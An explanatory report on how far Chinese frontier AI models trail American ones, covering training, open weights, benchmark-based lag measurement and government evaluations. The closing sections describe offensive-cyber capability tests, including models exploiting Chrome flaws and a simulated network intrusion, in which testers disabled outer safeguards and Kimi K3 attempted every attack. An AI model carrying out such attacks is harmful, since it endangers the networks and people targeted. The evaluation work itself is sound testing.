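# The US–China Gap in Frontier AI: How Far Behind Chinese Models Are, How They Catch Up, and Whether a Lead Can Last

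## The two countries' AI developers and the question of a lasting lead

Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and software agents that write code and operate computers. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these models at a given date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates that every frontier model from 2023 to at least the end of 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

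People disagree about what that record means for the future. Some expect AI to resemble most other technologies, where a lead of some months is worth having but wears off as rivals learn to build the same thing. Others expect that the leading country's models will at some point become powerful enough to widen the lead by themselves. Which view is right affects how much either government would risk to be first.

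### The developers

Three American companies matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google makes the Gemini models through its research arm, Google DeepMind. At the start of December 2026, their strongest public models are GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Meta and SpaceXAI also compete near the top.

More companies compete in China. DeepSeek is a start-up whose R1 model shook stock markets in January 2025. Its current large model is V4-Pro, which DeepSeek dates to August 2026 in its release list. In September it added V4.1-Flash, which is smaller, costs less to run, and beat Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some of DeepSeek's own tests, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, builds the Qwen models. Its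 flagship model, Qwen4-Max, dates from 16 November 2026.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models and began selling access to the newest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM series and released GLM-5.4 in November through its subscription service for programmers (TechNode, *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context*, 2026). MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong, launched the most recent model, M4, on 3 December (Liu, *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*, 2026).

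### How a developer makes a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Millions or trillions of adjustable numbers inside the function determine those probabilities. These numbers start out random, so the first predictions are random too.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the function over an enormous collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the correct next token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the numbers come to encode grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because these help to predict text. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) gives a figure of 36 trillion tokens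 for one model, which was built on Alibaba's Qwen for Southeast Asian languages.

The amount of computation depends on how much text the developer uses and how many of the model's parameters process each token. Most Chinese developers therefore favour mixture of experts, a design in which only a small part of the model works on any one token. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, but MiniMax says only 66 billion of them, about 2.4 percent, are active at a time.

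After pretraining, a model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. They usually start with examples of good answers, then move to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and an automatic checker or another model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. With enough of this training, a model can learn to work through a long problem before it answers. Developers call this a reasoning model.

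This second stage has also come to require a lot of computation. MiniMax used the equivalent of 20 percent of M4's pretraining computation on reinforcement learning. It ran the model's attempts in up to millions of sandboxes, which are computer environments isolated from anything outside, and trained specialist versions in 28 fields before merging them. A developer that already has a good base can evidently use the second stage to improve its product within a couple of months, without repeating pretraining. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. TMTPost's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* reports that GLM-5.3 kept its predecessor's pretrained base, and that its gains in coding, long tasks and cybersecurity came mainly from a larger second stage.

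After training, running a model for customers (inference) takes computation for every token the model reads or writes. People's Daily reports that China uses more than 500 trillion tokens a day. Serving customers uses chips that could otherwise go to research, but it also brings in money for the next model.

### What a follower has to obtain

To repeat a leader's advance, a follower needs computing power, data, methods and people, and each of these poses a different problem.

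Developers need computing power, or compute, at every stage. It comes from specialised chips, which they have to buy, rent or smuggle, and the United States restricts sales of these chips to China through export controls. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives, named those controls and a shortage of capital as the two constraints on Chinese developers, especially start-ups. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave M4 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power.

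Any large company can gather text from the web for pretraining. The second stage of training needs scarcer data: high-quality worked answers and tasks that a computer can score. A developer can generate worked answers with a stronger model. Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation, and American companies accuse several Chinese developers of doing it on a large scale without permission.

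Methods are the designs and training recipes that determine how much ability a developer gets from its chips and data. Many circulate freely. Chan told the committee that DeepSeek devised a way for models to process long texts with less computation, and that Z.AI adopted it. Unpublished knowledge, including which approaches failed, stays with the researchers who did the work, so a developer trying to catch up may have to hire them or spend time and computation rediscovering it.

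Developers can partly make up for a shortage of one input with another. Better methods save computation, for instance, and distillation replaces some of the experiments a leader had to run. Chan thinks Chinese developers have probably stayed close through a mix of efficient design, smuggled chips, computing power abroad, distillation and other factors. Nobody has measured how much each contributed.

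### Open and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They hold everything that training put into the model, and they are stored in an ordinary computer file. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without having paid to train it, so companies with secret weights guard them closely.

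Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run on their own machines and train further. Many people call these models open source, but the developers generally withhold the training data and much of the training method, so downloaders lack what they would need to build the model from scratch. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers pay to use it over the internet.

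Most leading American models are closed, while Chinese developers became known for open ones. But OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, and Chinese developers have become less consistently open. Alibaba released the weights of earlier flagships but not those of Qwen4-Max (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Some weeks later, it released the weights of only a much smaller related model (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*). MiniMax has promised to release M4's weights once safety tests are complete, but TrustList's *MiniMax M4* gives no date.

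DeepSeek has gone further and set written conditions for releasing model weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The company compares each new model with existing ones in several areas of risk, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological dangers. It can release a model that ranks below the strongest open-weight model, but one that equals or surpasses it needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. If a model reaches the world frontier in one of these areas, DeepSeek will withhold the weights unless it has documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. These conditions make the company less open as its models catch up with the frontier.

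### Lag and gap

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. A single benchmark can mislead. On DeepSWE, a coding test, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.2, according to figures Stan relays. On Terminal-Bench, which also tests work at a computer, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5, Opus 5.5 scored 59.6, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. By choosing the right benchmark, a company could present any of the three as better than at least one of the others. Several organisations therefore combine many benchmarks into one index.

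Such an index supports two comparisons between countries, which public debate often confuses. The capability gap is the difference in points between the two countries' best models on the same date. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that when the model came out in October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 each. The gap on that index was therefore three points that day. The capability lag is the number of months between one country's first model at a given level and the other country's first model at the same level.

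The lag in months and the gap in ability don't always change together. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January and its successor scores 110 in July, when a Chinese model first reaches 100. The lag is six months and the gap in July is 10 points. If the American developers had progressed twice as fast and reached 120 by July, the lag would still be six months, but the gap would be 20 points. As a rough rule, the gap equals the lag multiplied by the leader's rate of progress. This would matter a great deal if AI progress sped up, because a follower could stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in ability.

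### Fast followers and lasting leads

A fast follower is a developer that reproduces frontier advances soon after others make them. Moonshot is an example. Artificial Analysis ranked its Kimi K3 model third in the world in July 2026, shortly after its release. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

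The leader hopes for a first-mover advantage, a benefit of being first that later arrivals cannot get by matching the product. A company with the only model of its kind can charge a high price, but only until a rival offers something similar for less, and Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The early income counts as a first-mover advantage only if it buys something the follower cannot get later. In AI, the usual candidate is research, because a sufficiently capable model could help build its successor, and so on, faster than any follower could copy. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

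Some version of this expectation influences policy in Washington. According to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), the American government treats the lead in frontier AI as critical because whoever controls the most advanced systems is likely to dominate militarily, economically and technologically for years. That is a weaker claim than permanent dominance, but it supports much the same policy. There is less evidence that Beijing holds such a belief. DeepSeek and Alibaba speak of building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but by Chan's account China's policymakers aim instead to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services. A government can still worry about a rival that believes in a permanent lead, even if it doesn't believe in one itself.

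Anyone who believes that a lead in AI could become permanent will see restraint as surrender, since a country that pauses for six months might never be able to catch up. The record since 2023 seems to be evidence against a permanent lead, because Chinese developers have fallen behind many times and each time reached the old frontier within months or, at worst, a little over a year. But none of the models in those episodes was yet powerful enough to do what the theory of a permanent lead requires, so the record may be weaker evidence about the future than it appears.

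Whether a lead can last affects any agreement on AI that the two governments might make. Both have voiced alarm about the technology. ABC News reports that in September 2026, ahead of an expected visit by Xi Jinping to Washington, China's minister of state security warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and threats to political security. If a lead of a few months can give one country a permanent advantage, a few months of secret violation can too, and neither side could safely sign an agreement without near-perfect means of detecting violations. If leads wear off, a violator gains only a temporary advantage, and the agreement can tolerate slower and less certain inspection. But when followers catch up quickly, a leader that slows down alone soon loses its lead, so restraint would have to bind the followers too, including any that publish their models' weights.

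## How a lag between models is measured

The hard part of measuring a capability lag is identifying the American model that a Chinese model has matched. Testers drop a benchmark once the best models score close to 100 percent on it, so models released a year or two apart have often been tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, both address this with a method from educational testing.

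### Item response theory

Item response theory can score exams in which students answer different questions. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, using only the record of right and wrong answers. CAISI (2026) treated AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Model i has an ability θᵢ, and task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 88 percent of the time when its ability is 2 higher, and 12 percent of the time when its ability is 2 lower.

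Nobody can observe these abilities and difficulties directly, so a computer starts from guesses and adjusts them all together until the formula makes the actual successes and failures as likely as possible. This puts models on one scale even if they have no test in common. Suppose model A solves 50 percent of some easy tasks and model B solves 88 percent, so B's ability is 2 higher than A's. On some harder tasks, B solves 12 percent and model C solves 50 percent, so C's ability is 2 higher than B's. C's ability is therefore 4 higher than A's, although A and C never attempted the same task.

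The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the probabilities unchanged. The analyst can therefore choose the zero point, and can also choose the unit. CAISI set the unit so that 400 points equal a tenfold increase in the odds of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 90 percent chance of success means odds of 9. The formula also assumes that a given lead multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, whether in chemistry or in coding, but real models are stronger in some subjects than in others.

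### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses each model's average score on a benchmark because results for individual questions are often unavailable. It models the expected score as σ(α[C − D]), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope.

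The slope describes how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To raise its score from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a shallow one.

Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* shows how the index links old and new models. Meta's LLaMA-65B, from early 2023, scored 54 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. GPT-4 scored 92 percent on GSM8K but only 1 percent on a much harder competition test, where GPT-5 later scored 91 percent. GPT-4 took both tests, so its results link LLaMA-65B to GPT-5. To fix the scale, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

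A single number can't show that a model is better at some kinds of task than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the answers would be the same.

Another objection is that equal differences in ECI points need not be equal differences in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares them to IQ points, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. This is a serious problem for measuring a capability gap in points, but less of one for measuring a lag in months, because finding an equally capable earlier model depends mainly on how the models rank in capability.

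### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026, before DeepSeek updated the model in August. It ran the model on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends and checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a science test. The evaluation covered nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the benchmarks were not public: PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and a version of the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles.

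| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (not public) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
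| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| **All** | **Ability score** | **1260** | **999** | **749** | **800** |

V4 Pro's score of 800 is 460 points below GPT-5.5's 1260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90 percent of the time, its odds are 9. V4 Pro's odds are then 9 divided by 14, or about 0.64, which means it solves the task about 39 percent of the time.

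None of the nine rows seems to show a difference that large. For example, GPT-5.5's 71 percent on the hacking challenges of CTF-Archive-Diamond, against V4 Pro's 32, is only a fivefold difference in odds. Overall scores understate the difference because a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty, and both models solve the easiest and fail the hardest. If GPT-5.5 solved three tasks 99.9, 90 and 10 percent of the time, V4 Pro, with odds 14 times lower, would solve them about 99, 39 and 1 percent of the time. The averages would be 67 and 46 percent, and the odds would appear to differ by a factor of little more than two.

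To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI looked for the American model that scored closest to V4 Pro. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, a little over eight months before V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026. CAISI also drew a trend line for each country through the models that set a new national high score, and the American line ran roughly eight months ahead.

The margin of error on V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way. The American frontier rose by roughly 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or more than 50 points a month, so the margin changes the estimated lag by about half a month in either direction. The choice of tests could easily change it by more.

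### The dispute over the eight months

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro closer to the frontier. CAISI interprets them as showing that the model is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek's technical paper made a more modest claim, placing the model three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

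Both sides' reports could be accurate. Even in CAISI's results, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, FrontierScience and all three maths tests. It fell well behind on hacking, PortBench and the reasoning puzzles. The maths tests no longer separate strong models. On OTIS-AIME-2025, which has only 30 problems, GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro differ by about one.

Critics can fairly object that outsiders cannot check the non-public tests, and that CAISI belongs to the government of China's main rival. The argument for such tests is that developers can tune their models for public ones, or accidentally train on the answers. V4 Pro scored 74 percent on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 44 percent on the non-public PortBench. That drop alone is not evidence of tuning, because PortBench may simply be harder. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, had a similar drop, from 73 to 41 percent.

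The weighting is also open to question. CAISI weighted each domain equally but used only one benchmark each for cyber and abstract reasoning, so those two tests counted for far more than any one maths test. V4 Pro did badly on both, and CAISI had to estimate its cyber score from a subset of the tasks.

By July 2026 CAISI had changed its test suite. The results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) no longer include ARC-AGI-2 or any abstract reasoning domain. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. But GLM-5.2 beat V4 Pro by more than three percentage points on only one of the eight tests they shared, so the change of suite may explain some of the apparent drop in the lag from eight months to six.

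The tests may also understate what some models can do. CAISI ran agent tasks with one standard program and capped the tokens each model could use. This treats the models equally, but it can lower the score of a model that works better with other software or needs to reason at greater length. The prompt can also affect results, as GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics when CAISI tested it without a prompt supplied by Z.ai.

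CAISI's main defence is that it committed to its benchmark suite in advance, and so did not pick tests after seeing V4 Pro do badly on them. DeepSeek, by contrast, chose which benchmarks to report. But CAISI's suite may still have been poorly balanced, and outsiders cannot check the private tests.

Epoch AI's data provide better support for the eight-month lag. In September 2026, Epoch listed the April version of V4 Pro at 149.2 on the ECI, less than a point below GPT-5. The ECI uses many more benchmarks than CAISI does and includes some results reported by developers. The two methods share some tests, so they are not fully independent, but the ECI match with GPT-5 does not depend on CAISI's private benchmarks.

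### From an ECI score to a number of months

A lag stated in months can hide considerable uncertainty, as it does for DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025. V3.2 scored 144.6 in Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries, while the first version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 25 March 2025, scored 144.0. Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal, so by this measure V3.2 was about eight months behind.

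The uncertainty interval for V3.2 ran from 141.0 to 147.2, a span of 6.2 points. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on this scale, so the interval covers about five months of progress. V3.2's estimated lag of eight months could therefore be anywhere from about six to 11 months, not counting any error in Gemini's score.

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking reached this level before DeepSeek's V3.2, scoring 145.3 in July 2025, four months after Gemini 2.5 Pro. China's lag at this level of ability was therefore four months, although DeepSeek's was eight.

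Epoch's seven-month average also includes the waits between releases. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and calculates how long ago the American frontier reached that level. The lag therefore grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops. Chinese developers barely improved on Alibaba's July score before December, so the measured lag grew from about four months to about eight in that time.

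Scores also change when Epoch adds new results. By September 2026 it had raised V3.2's score by nearly two points to 146.5, within a point of OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025. The frontier usually takes about a month and a half to gain that much, but the matching date moved by only three weeks because frontier models come out at irregular intervals.

### Why estimates disagree

Some rankings measure what people prefer. Arena, for example, asks people to choose between two models' answers and calculates ratings from the votes. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). But K3 scored lower on the ECI, with 157.3 against 162.5 for Fable 5 and 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. People can judge whether a web page looks good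 much more easily than whether a long proof is correct.

Commentators sometimes express the gap between two such ratings as a percentage, which is misleading because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Ratings of 1,500 and 1,480 differ by 1.3 percent, but adding 1,000 to both would shrink that percentage without changing either model. Under the usual rating formula, a 20-point gap means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 53 percent of the time. Converting the gap into months requires knowing how quickly the leaders' ratings rise.

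Indexes built from many benchmarks also disagree. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of Artificial Analysis's index. The ECI estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how well it separates models, so it depends less on hand-chosen weights. An index weighted towards everyday commercial work may still be more useful to a company choosing a model.

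The lag also varies by domain and by the length of the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks and found it comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. It then tested V4 Pro on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4 Pro did worse on this than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and says AISI's setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly.

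Kimi K3's results were even more uneven. In July 2026, the month it topped Arena's front-end test, two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, gave it 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's code. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks. K3's overall cyber score had a wide margin of error because it came from this one benchmark.

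The number of tokens a test allows can shorten or lengthen the measured lag. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. A tighter limit would have stopped both models early and made them look equal. A limit in dollars would also change the results, because the models differ in price. AISI estimated that a full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could run the Chinese model about 70 times for the price of one run with the American model.

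### Looking backward and looking forward

All the lags so far in this section are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current ability. A forward-looking lag measures how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current ability. Once the follower gets there, both lags describe the same interval. Nobody could have known in August 2025 that GPT-5's forward-looking lag would be about eight months.

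Before then, the two can differ widely. For K3, scaling01 calculated a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, because its preliminary ECI score fell between those of two American models from February and March 2026. Epoch's later, higher score for K3 falls between the same two models. For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 estimated an ECI of 161 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which launched in April 2026. Extending the trend of Chinese models put them at that level in March 2027, 11 months after the launch, with a range of about nine to 14 months. The forecast assumes that Chinese progress continues in a straight line.

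Both kinds of lag usually count from public release dates, so they miss any time that a company used a model internally first.

A government preparing for the spread of a dangerous ability needs the forward-looking lag. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as the time cyber defenders have to prepare before others can use today's strongest abilities without the same safeguards, but its estimate of four to seven months is backward-looking. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded, and AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. If followers take longer to match a large jump than a small one, defenders have more time than the backward-looking estimate implies.

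## What the measurements show since 2023

Published estimates of the Chinese lag range from almost nothing to 14 months because they cover different dates, subjects and tests. Most of the estimates in the table below come from Epoch AI and the British and American government testers, AISI and CAISI. Stanford University's annual AI Index and Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, express the gap as a percentage, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives their latest figures. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the lag at three to 12 months in a report that Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) presents in Chinese translation.

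| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag or gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Stanford | Best models in Arena's user votes | 1.7% | Measures what users prefer |
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since 2023 | 3 months | Counts American open-weight models too |
| Nov 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking and American models | Behind, no figure in months | Only eight benchmarks |
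| Dec 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Averages very different periods |
| Mar 2026 | Stanford | Best Chinese and American models | 2.7% | Does not convert into months |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 Pro and the frontier | 3–6 months | Developer's own estimate |
| Apr 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro and American models | 8 months | Depends heavily on two tests |
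| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models in 2026 | 4 months, 8 points | Generous rule for a tie |
| Jul 2026 | AISI | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on hacking | 4–7 months | One subject |
| Jul 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking | Changed set of tests |
| Jul 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 on hacking | Far behind, no figure in months | Two tests |
| 2026 | CNAS | Chinese and American models | 3–12 months | Range too wide to show a trend |
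| Oct 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Best Chinese and American models | About 3% | Does not convert into months |

### From 14 months to four

The longest lag in Epoch AI's data followed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. No Chinese model surpassed it on the ECI until May 2024, 14 months later. Yi-34B, which the Beijing start-up 01.AI released in November 2023, scored 117 on the index, compared with 126 for the first version of GPT-4.

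By July 2025 Alibaba had cut the lag to four months. The seven-month average combines a long lag in 2023 and 2024 with much shorter ones afterwards, so it is a poor guide to any one year.

Epoch found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. This is shorter than the average Chinese lag, even though nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight and the American frontier was closed. One reason is that American companies also released open-weight models. Meta's Llama 2-70B, for example, scored 113 in July 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen-14B approached that score only in late September, so the open-weight lag at that level was shorter than the Chinese one.

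CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot, in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model up to then, though still behind the leading American models. CAISI did not convert the results into a lag in months, and any single figure would have been hard to defend because the gap varied by subject. On the maths test OTIS-AIME-2025, K2 Thinking scored 84 percent, while Anthropic's Opus 4, a model five and a half months older, scored 67 percent. On CVE-Bench, a hacking test, K2 Thinking scored 51 percent and Opus 4 scored 67 percent.

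### A wider gap in January 2026 and a narrower one by July

In January 2026, Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor and co-founder of Z.ai, told a conference in Beijing that the gap might be growing, even though China's open releases had led some people to think its models had overtaken American ones. The same month, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years.

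Epoch's scores support Tang's claim for the half-year before he spoke. In late July 2025, the best Chinese model scored 145.3 and the best American model, xAI's Grok 4, scored 147.4, a gap of about two points. In December, the best Chinese score was still 145.3, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0, which widened the gap to almost nine points.

Chinese developers then started to gain again. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, about eight points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which led with 159.4. In July, Kimi K3 scored 157.3, about five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 at 162.5. Epoch revises its scores by a point or two as results come in, and each score has a margin of error of several points, so the small change in the gap between December and April may be noise. The earlier rise from two points to almost nine is harder to attribute to noise.

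By Epoch's scores, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model in dispute, was not the best Chinese model when it came out. CAISI placed it eight months behind, and Epoch's score for it implied the same gap. But Moonshot's K2.6, released four days earlier, scored about two points higher. The first American model to reach K2.6's level was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so on that measure China was five months behind, even though DeepSeek was eight months behind.

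In its second comparison of open-weight and closed models, which covers January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight points on its index. The four-month figure depends on a generous rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score outright raised the average lag to six months. The eight-point gap fits this longer figure better, because the frontier has recently advanced by about 14 points a year, or eight points in about seven months.

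Even an estimate of six months may understate the gap. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and that American companies sometimes hold back their best models.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, the figure had fallen to about 3 percent. Tang spoke before this improvement, so he and Bloomberg Intelligence could both be right about the direction of change.

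Percentage gaps in ECI scores, like those in Arena ratings, are a poor measure of how many months behind a model is. Kimi K3 scored only 3.2 percent below Fable 5, yet estimates from the same index put K3 four to five months behind the frontier. GPT-5 scored 5 percent below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months later.

The size of the gap also depends on the scale used. China Daily reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15 percent earlier in 2026, while Stanford put it at 2.7 percent in March. Stanford described the gap as "effectively closed", and Chinese and American models have traded places at the top of its rankings several times since early 2025. On the ECI, however, no Chinese model led at any time from 2023 to the end of 2025. In Stanford's figures, the American lead shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, but had widened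 to 2.7 percent by March 2026.

### Kimi K3 in public rankings and government tests

Kimi K3 came near the top of public rankings soon after its release on 16 July 2026. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but said the model consistently beat the others in the company's tests.

A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published results that put K3 much further behind. One of their two tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google Chrome. Models earn partial credit for intermediate results. K3 scored 32 percent, while the top American models averaged 76 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which the best models achieved on an average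 of 20 tasks.

In the other test, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts, while the two most reliable models in earlier tests had done so in six and seven of 10. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

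K3 was still an advance for open-weight models. GLM-5.2, the previous leader, scored 24 percent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 in the network. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, but CAISI had measured 41 percent for GPT-5.5, which was already almost three months old. K3's lag on this test was therefore probably at least three months, though these results alone cannot show how much longer it was.

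The comparison has limits. The government testers called their results preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run. To measure the American models' full capabilities, they also switched off the outer safety systems that ordinary customers would have had in place. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

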